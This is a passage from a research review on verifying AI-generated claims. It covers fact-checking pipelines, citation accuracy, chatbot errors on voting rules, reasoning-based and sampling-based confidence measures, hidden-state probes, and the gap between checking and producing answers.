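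The team also tested whether experts could supply a reliable answer key. They hid claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four-fifths of these claims contained a planted error, so rejecting everything would have scored 80%, and the specialists must have missed between 24% and 49% of the errors. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% after four rounds of a different process, in which an AI agent that disagreed with the existing label submitted evidence and the experts decided which side had the better case. However, this meant that AI agents helped to revise the answer key, which may favour checkers that search in similar ways.

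Search agents can use the same method on their own answers. *FineVerify* (2026) breaks a question into sub-questions and checks a proposed answer against each of them. Using this method, GPT-5-mini answered about 61% of questions correctly on BrowseComp-Plus and 77% on DeepSearchQA, two tests of difficult search questions. Gemini 3 Flash reached 67% and 90%. The method beat a majority vote among answers with a modest amount of extra computation.

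### Whether citations support the text

A citation lets readers finish checking a claim themselves, if the source exists and supports the claim. *ReportBench* (2025) found both kinds of failure in AI research reports. One report described a system for counting bus passengers and cited a web address that doesn't exist. In another, OpenAI Deep Research credited a real paper to someone named Kulkarni, who isn't one of its authors.

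A system can also introduce errors when it assembles its report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems in which several agents write research notes, each with its own numbered list of references, and a writer combines the notes. A sentence in the report can match the notes but cite the wrong source number.

Published rates of citation accuracy differ widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews two tests of 100 research tasks each. In the first, from 2025, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search. In the second, from 2026, which used tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tests used different tasks and marking schemes, so the lower scores in the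 second don't show that citations got worse.

A citation may be a poor sign that a sentence is supported. In biographies generated by Perplexity, 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones had citations.

Checking citations also misses every claim without one. And a source can support a sentence but be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so Huang and colleagues search beyond a report's own references. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to the specific evidence for it and show where the evidence conflicts.

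### From evidence to verdict

A model that has the right evidence still has to work out what follows from it. Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024) tested this step alone in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. They gave 1,500 real claims with evidence to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim.

Most cases needed only deduction. One social media post mourned the 148 passengers and crew of a crashed airliner, but the evidence listed 144 passengers and six crew, which makes 150. Other cases required abduction, which means inferring the best explanation from partial evidence. One claim was that climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal, but most of the evidence was about long seasons on Neptune. The annotators counted the claim as supported because Pluto is near Neptune and probably similar.

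The table gives average error rates over all three models and several prompts, with the number of claims in brackets.

| Claims | Deduction | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia facts | 10.3% (471) | 32.0% (29) |
| Climate claims | 15.6% (398) | 48.6% (102) |
| Social media rumours | 20.1% (464) | 44.7% (36) |

The models clearly did worse when they had to infer an explanation, but some of those errors may have been reasonable caution. A careful reader might say that evidence about Neptune doesn't settle a claim about Pluto, and the test didn't allow that answer. Of the 102 climate claims in the right-hand column, 88 were labeled "supported". An average run made about 50 errors on these claims, so in at least 35 cases the model must have rejected a claim that the annotators had accepted on indirect evidence.

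Models often made more errors when they wrote out their reasoning first. GPT-4's error rate on the same 102 claims rose from 20.6% to 47.1% when it explained itself before giving a verdict. Explanations usually helped a little on deductions from Wikipedia. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gap may be different for current ones.

Splitting a claim can also change the verdict. In a master's thesis at Delft, *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims*, Chungkham (2025) tested this on political and other claims that fact-checkers had rated true, false or conflicting (a mix of accurate and misleading parts). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged each claim from the retrieved evidence, with and without a list of sub-questions. The sub-questions raised its F1 score on conflicting claims from 30.6 to 38.8 but lowered it on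 true claims from 41.2 to 31.7.

One true claim was that Senator Rand Paul's 2011 budget "included a big cut in the CDC", the US public health agency. Without sub-questions, the model found the proposed cut and labelled the claim true. With sub-questions, one of which was whether there was a significant reduction in the agency's funding, the model looked for proof that the cut had taken effect, found none and labelled the claim conflicting. Chungkham attributes 24 of 40 sampled errors on true claims to this kind of overthinking and another 12 to irrelevant evidence.

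With GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, splitting raised the score on conflicting claims from 3.2 to 25.4 and left the score on true claims almost unchanged. For the Llama model, training a second model to pick the best of ten written verdicts raised the average F1 over the three categories from 44.8 to 53.2, compared with 46.2 for a majority vote.

### Voting rules

Election authorities publish the rules on when and how to vote, so answers about them should be easy to check. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features on questions about these rules, using the wording of popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error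 could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When voting questions were asked in Spanish, 32% of answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

NPR covered the findings in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface and the website and found them similar. The published error rates don't separate failed searches from misread pages, so they can't be used to tell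 which step to fix.

In a *Washington Post* test, six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Of these guides, 48% didn't name a congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. The test traced some errors to the chatbots' sources. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it had cited a small website that made the same mistake. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated. A checker that accepted this site as evidence would have confirmed the error.

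Other tests give a wider range of results. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that counted nearly a third of voting answers as incomplete or outdated, a broader standard than the one behind the 13.9% figure. Chatbots did better with foreign propaganda, debunking false stories about three-quarters of the time in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine.

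### Sources that disagree, and claims without a source

FActScore assumes that the passages in its source don't conflict, but even Wikipedia's sometimes do. A table there listed one award that Sajid Nadiadwala won for directing the film *Kick*, while the text credited him with several. The verdict on a claim about his awards therefore depends on which passage the search returns. Counting sources is a poor way to settle such conflicts on the open web, because several sites may have copied the same mistake. DeepFact has a separate verdict, "inconclusive", for claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

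If nobody has written about a claim, a search returns "not found" whether the claim is true or false. A search that misses existing evidence gives the same result. In the FActScore study, human checkers marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported because his Wikipedia page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's page did.

Systems therefore need a rule for missing evidence, and *FineVerify* shows how much the choice can matter. When the method gave "not found" the same credit as "supported", GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%. Giving "not found" half credit instead of none changed the result by only half a point. Those questions all have published answers, so failing to find support is a reason to doubt a claim. It is a much weaker reason when the claim would leave no public trace, such as what a landlord and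 a tenant agreed by phone, which can only be checked by asking them.

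## Reasoning and uncertainty measures compared on the same questions

If no outside source settles a claim, a reader can judge it only by the model's written reasoning or an uncertainty score. Reasoning isn't a score, so researchers who compare the two usually have the model reason, answer and then state its confidence as a percentage. They can then compare that percentage with semantic entropy or token probabilities on the same questions, checking how well each ranks answers by risk of error, matches how often the answers are correct and helps the model decide when to abstain.

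### Ten short answers or one long argument

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, ran the most direct comparison. They gave DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, 270 questions that mixed factual recall and mathematics. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting it off at a set number of tokens, or by adding "Wait" if it stopped sooner. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten short answers without reasoning and counted the most common one as the model's answer. The ten answers together took about 220 tokens, so the fairest comparison is with about 220 tokens of reasoning.

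| Questions | Method | Tokens | Right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| All | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| All | Semantic entropy | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |
| Factual recall | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual recall | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual recall | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
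| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence after reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual recall, reasoning made the model's stated confidence almost as good a measure of uncertainty as semantic entropy, and the remaining gap is within the margin of error. Reasoning hardly changed the share of right answers. On mathematics, semantic entropy remained the better measure until the model had about 3,500 tokens to reason with.

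The overall AUROC for stated confidence after reasoning is 0.72, lower than for either kind of question alone. The overall figure can be lower because it also compares right answers to one kind of question with wrong answers to the other. The drop suggests that a stated confidence of 90% corresponded to different chances of being right on maths problems and trivia questions. Semantic entropy has no such drop, so it is safer to use for a single cut-off over mixed questions.

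But AUROC does not measure how many answers are right. On mathematics, only 25% of the short answers ranked by semantic entropy were right, so even perfect abstention would leave 25 right answers per 100 questions. With reasoning, the model got 56 right before any abstention. Many users would accept a worse ranking to get that many more right answers.

Stated confidence was a poor estimate of the probability that an answer was right. After 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it averaged about 95% for right answers and still about 80% for wrong ones.

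### Does reasoning create the confidence or reveal it?

Podolak and Verma consider whether the model has a hidden estimate of its own accuracy that it can report, or has none and can gauge its confidence only by writing out alternatives, much as semantic entropy is computed by sampling them. They favour the second explanation because stated confidence was close to useless without reasoning and improved as the reasoning got longer.

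Podolak and Verma also gave DeepSeek's reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict DeepSeek's final answer from a list of options. The more evenly GPT-4o-mini spread its probability over the options, the higher its uncertainty score. With 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. They conclude that almost all the information about confidence is in the reasoning text.

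However, the instructions for compiling the reader's options were to include both the correct answer and DeepSeek's final answer. These were the same when DeepSeek was right, but when it was wrong, the list could gain an extra option. This may have raised the reader's uncertainty on those questions and so made that uncertainty better at predicting DeepSeek's errors. Even a flawless test would show only that the text contains doubts, not that the model had none before it wrote them down.

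There is good evidence that models have a confidence estimate before they write any reasoning. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and state its confidence without reasoning first. They studied the hidden state at the line break right after the answer. A hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so this one could not be affected by the request for a confidence rating, which came later in the prompt. When they replaced it with the hidden state from a question on which the model had low confidence, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such effect.

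The hidden state there also accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically and retrieves the result when asked. They found a similar pattern in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, but the information was also spread through its reasoning text. However, Gemma's stated confidence performed slightly worse than its average token log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

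A model's hidden states can also contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got questions right over repeated attempts. But the direction in the hidden states that tracked accuracy was almost perpendicular to the direction that tracked stated confidence. When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, related measures of the two directions were nearly opposite at some layers. Miao and Ungar therefore had the model state its confidence in a separate step, and adjusted its hidden states so that its stated confidence matched the probe's estimate. This cut calibration error by a factor of four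 to seven.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split long reasoning into segments that each reached an intermediate answer, and trained probes on the model's hidden states to predict whether that answer was right. For the model that Podolak and Verma used, the AUROC was above 0.9 on competition maths. Stopping another model once such a probe was confident enough saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy, so the model had kept reasoning after its hidden states indicated a right answer.

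This doesn't settle the dispute, because by then the hidden states also reflect everything the model has written, including any alternatives it considered. A probe on a similar model without reasoning training did much worse, which fits the view that reasoning, or training to reason, creates part of the information. Probes may also detect the difficulty of a question instead of the quality of an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. After accounting for difficulty, it found that hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across different questions, though they could still help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

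Podolak and Verma report an AUROC of 0.66 on factual recall without reasoning, which is weak but well above chance, so their claim that no hidden estimate exists is too strong. It is more defensible to claim only that models often can't state a useful confidence until they have explored some alternatives.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) supports that narrower claim. It compares six reasoning models with versions of the same models that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got fewer answers right than its counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

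In one example, a model answered "Cleisthenes" every time the researchers interrupted its reasoning. Its confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out. Removing this kind of exploration from the reasoning made calibration significantly worse. Telling models to reason explicitly about their confidence helped only a little.

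In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points from low to high effort, and calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers) fell by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose slightly, but calibration error rose by much more than accuracy did.

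Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Since all of those answers are wrong, the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, so extra reasoning made both models more confident in their wrong answers.

This is compatible with the results on 270 questions, where the largest gain came from the first few hundred tokens. Even low effort includes some reasoning, so Mei and colleagues measured what happens after that first gain. Considering a few alternatives may be enough to show that an answer is a guess, while further reasoning can add more arguments for that answer.

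The study also had models re-examine reasoning in a new session. In one case, a model gave 1961, with 75% confidence, as the date of an artwork that Jasper Johns commissioned from Richard Serra. The correct year is 1969. When asked to find flaws, the model identified that the reasoning relied on rough guesses about the artists' lives and lowered its confidence to 20%. A neutral request to rate the reasoning slightly increased average calibration error, but requests to look for flaws reduced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, however, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became better calibrated. The test didn't measure whether right answers received higher confidence than wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether re-examination helps distinguish them or mainly lowers confidence in general.

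### Two attempts are better than one

If one long chain of reasoning already explores the alternatives, a second chain should add little information about confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this with three reasoning models on 17 tasks. They compared stated confidence, agreement between the final answers of several full attempts, and a simple average of the two:

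score = ½ × share of attempts that give the most common answer + ½ × average confidence stated for that answer.

If two attempts both answer B, each with 90% confidence, the agreement is 1 and the score is 0.95. If one attempt answers B at 90% and the other answers C at 70%, the agreement is 0.5. The tie is broken at random, so the score is 0.7 if B is chosen and 0.6 if C is chosen. Stated confidence alone would be 90% if B were chosen, which would not reflect the disagreement.

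The table gives the average AUROC for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | Confidence, 1 attempt | Confidence, 8 attempts | Agreement, 8 attempts | Both, 2 attempts | Both, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Sciences and economics | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

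In all three groups, combining agreement and stated confidence over two attempts worked better than using either measure alone over eight. A single chain of reasoning therefore misses some of the information that sampling can provide. The exact weights given to the two measures make little difference, as long as both count. Stated confidence usually ranked answers better than agreement did, but in law, agreement over eight attempts (0.668) did better than stated confidence (0.594).

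Del and colleagues also found that, for the same number of tokens, agreement was less informative when a model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. This may partly explain why semantic entropy did so well in Podolak and Verma's test, which sampled answers with no reasoning. Long reasoning may lead a model to the same wrong answer each time, where quick guesses would have differed.

### Doubts voiced along the way

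A model's reasoning may contain more specific doubts than a single percentage at the end can express, such as "I think he was born in Leeds, but I'm not sure". In *Can You Trust What I Think?*, Xu (2026) examined whether such remarks identify the false claims in biographies written by versions of DeepSeek's reasoning models. A language model labelled each factual sentence in the reasoning as speculation, low certainty or high certainty, and matched the sentences to claims in the biography. The FActScore method then checked the claims against Wikipedia.

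The models were more likely to include a claim in the biography when they had expressed high certainty about it in their reasoning, but they also included many doubtful claims without mentioning the doubt. Certainty was somewhat related to truth in models with at least 8 billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. Removing claims that rested on speculation or low certainty could raise the share of supported claims, but it also made the biography shorter. These results are preliminary, and Xu doesn't report effect sizes.

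Xu also had the models judge whether each claim was true or false. They did better when they saw only the claim than when they also saw their full reasoning, which could mislead them. Chain-of-Verification worked better when the model couldn't see its draft, for a similar reason. However, a small separate classifier did best when given both the claim and the few sentences of reasoning that supported it, so the reasoning does contain useful information.

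Hedging alone is a weak predictor of whether an answer is correct. Del and colleagues had models read complete reasoning and rate confidence from signs of doubt in the wording. This was the worst of six methods of estimating confidence in all three groups of tasks. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.676, compared with 0.738 when the models reading the reasoning checked whether the steps were valid.

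### A one-word check against simple likelihood

Asking a model whether its own answer is right takes less compute than long reasoning and might substitute for it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares such a check with likelihood on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on school science and one on common misconceptions. Each of five models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, picked the option with the highest average log-probability per token. It then judged that answer without written reasoning, using a version of P(True), the one-word check from Kadavath and colleagues.

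The table gives the AUROC of three scores. "Average" and "total" are the model's probability for its chosen option, based on the average or the total log-probability of each option's tokens.

| Model | Science: average | Science: self-check | Science: total | Misconceptions: average | Misconceptions: self-check | Misconceptions: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
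| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

The check was a large improvement for three models on the science questions. It did much worse on the misconception questions, where total likelihood did better for every model. TinyLlama scored 0.363 there, which is worse than guessing, meaning the check tended to rate its wrong answers higher than its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to rate it as correct when it checks its answer. Phalod offers a similar explanation but notes that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

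The results for abstention are less favourable to the self-check than the AUROC suggests. If Qwen-7B answered only the half of the science questions with the highest scores, 12.1% of its answers would be wrong with the self-check and 14.8% with total likelihood. If it answered 80% of them, the error rates would be 27.1% with the self-check and 23.5% with total likelihood. Part of the advantage of total likelihood may come from sometimes picking a different answer. Total likelihood also needs no second pass through the model. In some cases the self-check improved the ranking but made calibration worse.

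The poor results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B are weak evidence about reasoning, because the test did not allow this reasoning model to reason. It got only 27.8% of the science questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Probabilities for the parts of a claim

The methods so far give one score to a whole answer. A hybrid can keep the structure of an argument and attach a probability to each part. *Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2026) describes a system that splits a claim into a tree of smaller claims and retrieves evidence for the smallest ones from text, images, video or audio. A language model estimates how likely each of these is to be true, starting with a rough probability, then adjusting it after each piece of evidence and explaining the adjustment in writing.

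For example, one claim about a news video was that the Webb telescope's primary camera would capture the first photons. The system put the probability at 30% after noting a rocket in the image, 70% after an image of the telescope and 80% after seeing the telescope's name on the rocket. A reader can see how the system reached 80% and, in this case, why to distrust it, because the evidence shows that the video is about the telescope but doesn't concern which camera will capture the first photons.

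The system then has to combine the probabilities of the parts. If a claim H consists of parts A and B, the rule is

P(H) = P(A given B) × P(B).

The first factor matters because the parts are often related. For instance, a storm that hit one island is more likely to have hit the next. The product is correct if the probabilities are, but like the product of step scores, it shrinks as parts are added, so a detailed claim can score lower than a vague one. Sanders and Van Durme therefore often use the average, which can be high even when one part is probably false. Three parts at 95% and one at 5% average 72.5%, although the whole claim is almost certainly false. Their third option, having a language model weigh the parts, gave the best results but is harder for a reader to follow.

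With that option, the system correctly answered 95.6% of a set of school science questions and 68.8% of questions about television episodes. It beat the earlier systems on the television questions. On 46 questions about news videos, its accuracy rose from 76% to 89% when it searched the video again for evidence about specific sub-claims. With the extra search, it answered one more question correctly than the best ordinary video model.

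These tests show that the system can choose between answers, but not that its probabilities are accurate. The test of its probabilities compared them with people's judgements of 3,600 ambiguous images, not with how often the claims were true. For now, Sanders and Van Durme have a stronger case that the tree helps people find the doubtful part of a claim than that claims it rates 80% likely are true 80% of the time.

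### Matching the measure to the claim

For derived results, such as answers to maths problems, the model should reason first, because this produces many more right answers. A second attempt and a stated confidence then give a good ranking of the answers by how likely they are to be right, with modest extra computation. A reader still has to check the steps to locate a mistake.

For recalled facts, several short answers rank the risk of error about as well as one argument of the same total length, and they avoid the danger that a long argument will strengthen a wrong belief. Neither approach is reliable on misconceptions that the model repeats. A long answer with many facts needs a score for each claim. If the model is large enough, doubts expressed in the reasoning about a claim can help score it.

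A user who needs a probability should first calibrate any of these scores on answers already marked right or wrong, ideally separately for facts and calculations, because the same stated confidence can mean different things for each. Getting a probability for forecasts and judgements is harder still, because nearly all of these tests used questions with an answer key.

When a source exists, consulting it can help far more than longer reasoning. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and longer reasoning made them more overconfident. A system that searched for evidence was right 89.3% of the time.

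## Whether checking a claim is easier than producing it

Most of the methods described so far end with a model judging an answer, often one it wrote itself. This helps only if the model can judge answers it couldn't reliably produce. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Many researchers expect models to be better at judging answers than at producing them, and for some problems they clearly are.

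### Factoring, Sudoku and memory

Suppose someone multiplies two prime numbers of 1,000 digits each and publishes only the product. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Computer scientists use NP for the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check and P for those quick to solve. Most believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. Anyone with a quick check can also look for a solution by testing one candidate after another, so *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap to the computation the search requires.

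This argument covers only problems that have a quick check, and some problems involving the same primes lack one. Anyone can produce a number with exactly two large prime factors by multiplying two primes, but someone who sees only the number has no quick way to confirm this unless they are also given the primes. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives more everyday examples. A finished Sudoku is trivial to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. An answer key makes even a hard competition problem easy to mark.

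Recalled facts have no such test. To reject "sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" from memory, a model needs some information about what sotorasib does target, and with that information it could have named the target itself. On this view, checking a recalled fact should be no easier than producing it.

The opposing view is that checking is easier, as it often is for people, who can recognize a name they couldn't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, add two reasons to expect the same of language models. A model giving a verdict only has to choose between two words, whereas it can go wrong at every word of an answer. Learning to separate right answers from wrong ones is also generally easier than learning the probability of every possible answer.

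### Three kinds of gap

Davidson and colleagues argue that people use one name for three different gaps. One is the factual gap, between recognizing a fact and recalling it. Researchers can measure this gap objectively and trace it to particular training sentences. Another is the computational gap, between checking a solution and finding one, as with factoring. It is just as easy to measure, but the skills behind it come from examples scattered throughout the training data.

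The aesthetic gap is the difference in difficulty between recognizing good work and creating it. A reader can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him, and a model can rate a stronger model's writing above its own. *Rubric Curriculum RL* suggests that the gap is especially wide in creative work because the result must be both good and new. But judgments of quality are only approximate, so picking the best of many drafts raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good draft.

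### Teaching models invented facts

The factual gap is hard to study with real facts because nobody knows how often a model saw each one in training. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each of them. They trained two models from each of four families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama) on these sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The training included no questions. At every stage, the researchers asked each model to produce the answer ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and to judge a proposed answer.

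In all eight models, verification improved before generation. At some points in training, a model's verdicts were well above chance while it could produce almost none of the answers. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smallest Phi model still had one at the end. Training loss, which developers normally monitor, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

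The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' accuracy at producing the invented answers collapsed. Their accuracy at verifying those answers fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, especially in the larger models.

Part of this lead may come from easy checks. The paper's examples of wrong pairings match a real question with an invented answer, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model could reject that pairing because it knows about malaria, and accept the true one only because the two strange names had appeared together. Telling Hoibalbali apart from another invented cure for the same disease would be a harder test.

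The third experiment came closer to that test, and the models failed it. Davidson and colleagues rewrote every sentence about a fact to give a new answer, then continued training the models. When asked the question, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to judge both answers, they accepted the old one too. They call this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences didn't include any statement that the old answer was now wrong. Real news often leaves this out too, as when an article about a new chief executive doesn't mention the previous one. A model that checks a claim against its own memory can therefore confirm something that stopped being true years ago.

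### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The team tested whether large commercial models behave the same way, using records from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models for S&P 500 closing values, NBA game scores and winning Mega Millions numbers. They made the false versions by changing index values by up to 2% and game scores by up to ten points, and by replacing two of the five main lottery numbers.

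The models often could neither produce nor verify claims about events with little coverage. As coverage increased, verification improved first, then generation. This happened earliest for the share index and later for basketball. The models never fully mastered the lottery numbers for any year.

The next table averages results over the three subjects, with the models set to low reasoning effort. "Verdicts right" is the average of the two columns before it. The last column is the score a model would get if it judged correctly whenever it could produce the answer and guessed at random otherwise. If it can produce a share g of the answers, that score is g + (1 − g)/2.

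| Model | Answers right | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Verdicts right | Known answers plus coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |

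GPT-5.4's verdicts were right 28 percentage points more often than its answers, but guessing accounts for nearly all of the difference. None of the six models beat the coin-flip score by more than about a point. Davidson and colleagues define a measure of verification that corrects for guessing, but the gaps they report for these models are uncorrected.

The averages obscure a gap between checking and producing at intermediate levels of coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, which would predict that 75% of its verdicts are right. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, an average of 84%. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about such a game and Alice is right. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. In the remaining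 cases it accepts both scores or neither. Having the model check both scores is much more useful than asking it for the score directly, but it works only if Alice or Bob already has the right answer.

More reasoning didn't help the models produce more answers. When GPT-5.4 mini went from low to medium effort, it accepted 91% of true claims instead of 71%, but its rejections of false ones fell from 54% to 43%, so it had mostly become more likely to accept any claim. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives a more favorable picture of reasoning. It estimates that the strongest of 13 models have stored over 95% of the Wikipedia facts tested, and that their errors come mainly from failures of recall, which reasoning can help to overcome. The results may differ because a model can reach a Wikipedia fact through related ones but has little to reason from when asked about a lottery draw.

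Models can also be less likely to decline when asked to judge a claim than when asked to produce one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to produce lottery numbers, but no model declined to judge them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false lottery result 40% of the time.

### Easy problems and strong writers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a verifier succeed on problems that require reasoning. The study used 12 benchmarks with 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. Fifteen models, GPT-4o and 14 open ones with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each wrote 64 solutions to every problem. Each model then judged a sample of the solutions from all 15 models without an answer key, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

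Verifiers accepted correct solutions more often when the problem was easier. A problem counted as easy if most of the models could solve it. The share of wrong solutions that verifiers rejected, called the true negative rate, showed no consistent relationship with difficulty. The verifiers' written reasoning suggests why they accepted fewer correct solutions to hard problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they could make a mistake on a hard problem and reject a correct solution. Among hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. A verifier that works this way doesn't benefit from the asymmetry in factoring, where checking an answer is easier than finding it, because it is doing the original task again.

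Errors by stronger models were harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. These rates come from problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the choice of problems can't explain the gap. The weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

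A better verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest ones, verification accuracy barely rose with the verifier's own ability, and GPT-4o improved results little more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Most of these models are small or old by current standards, so the rates will have changed. But Zhou and colleagues found the same effect of generator strength in reasoning models. This finding matters most for the future, because it means verifiers have to improve just to keep up with stronger generators.

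### What an imperfect verifier adds

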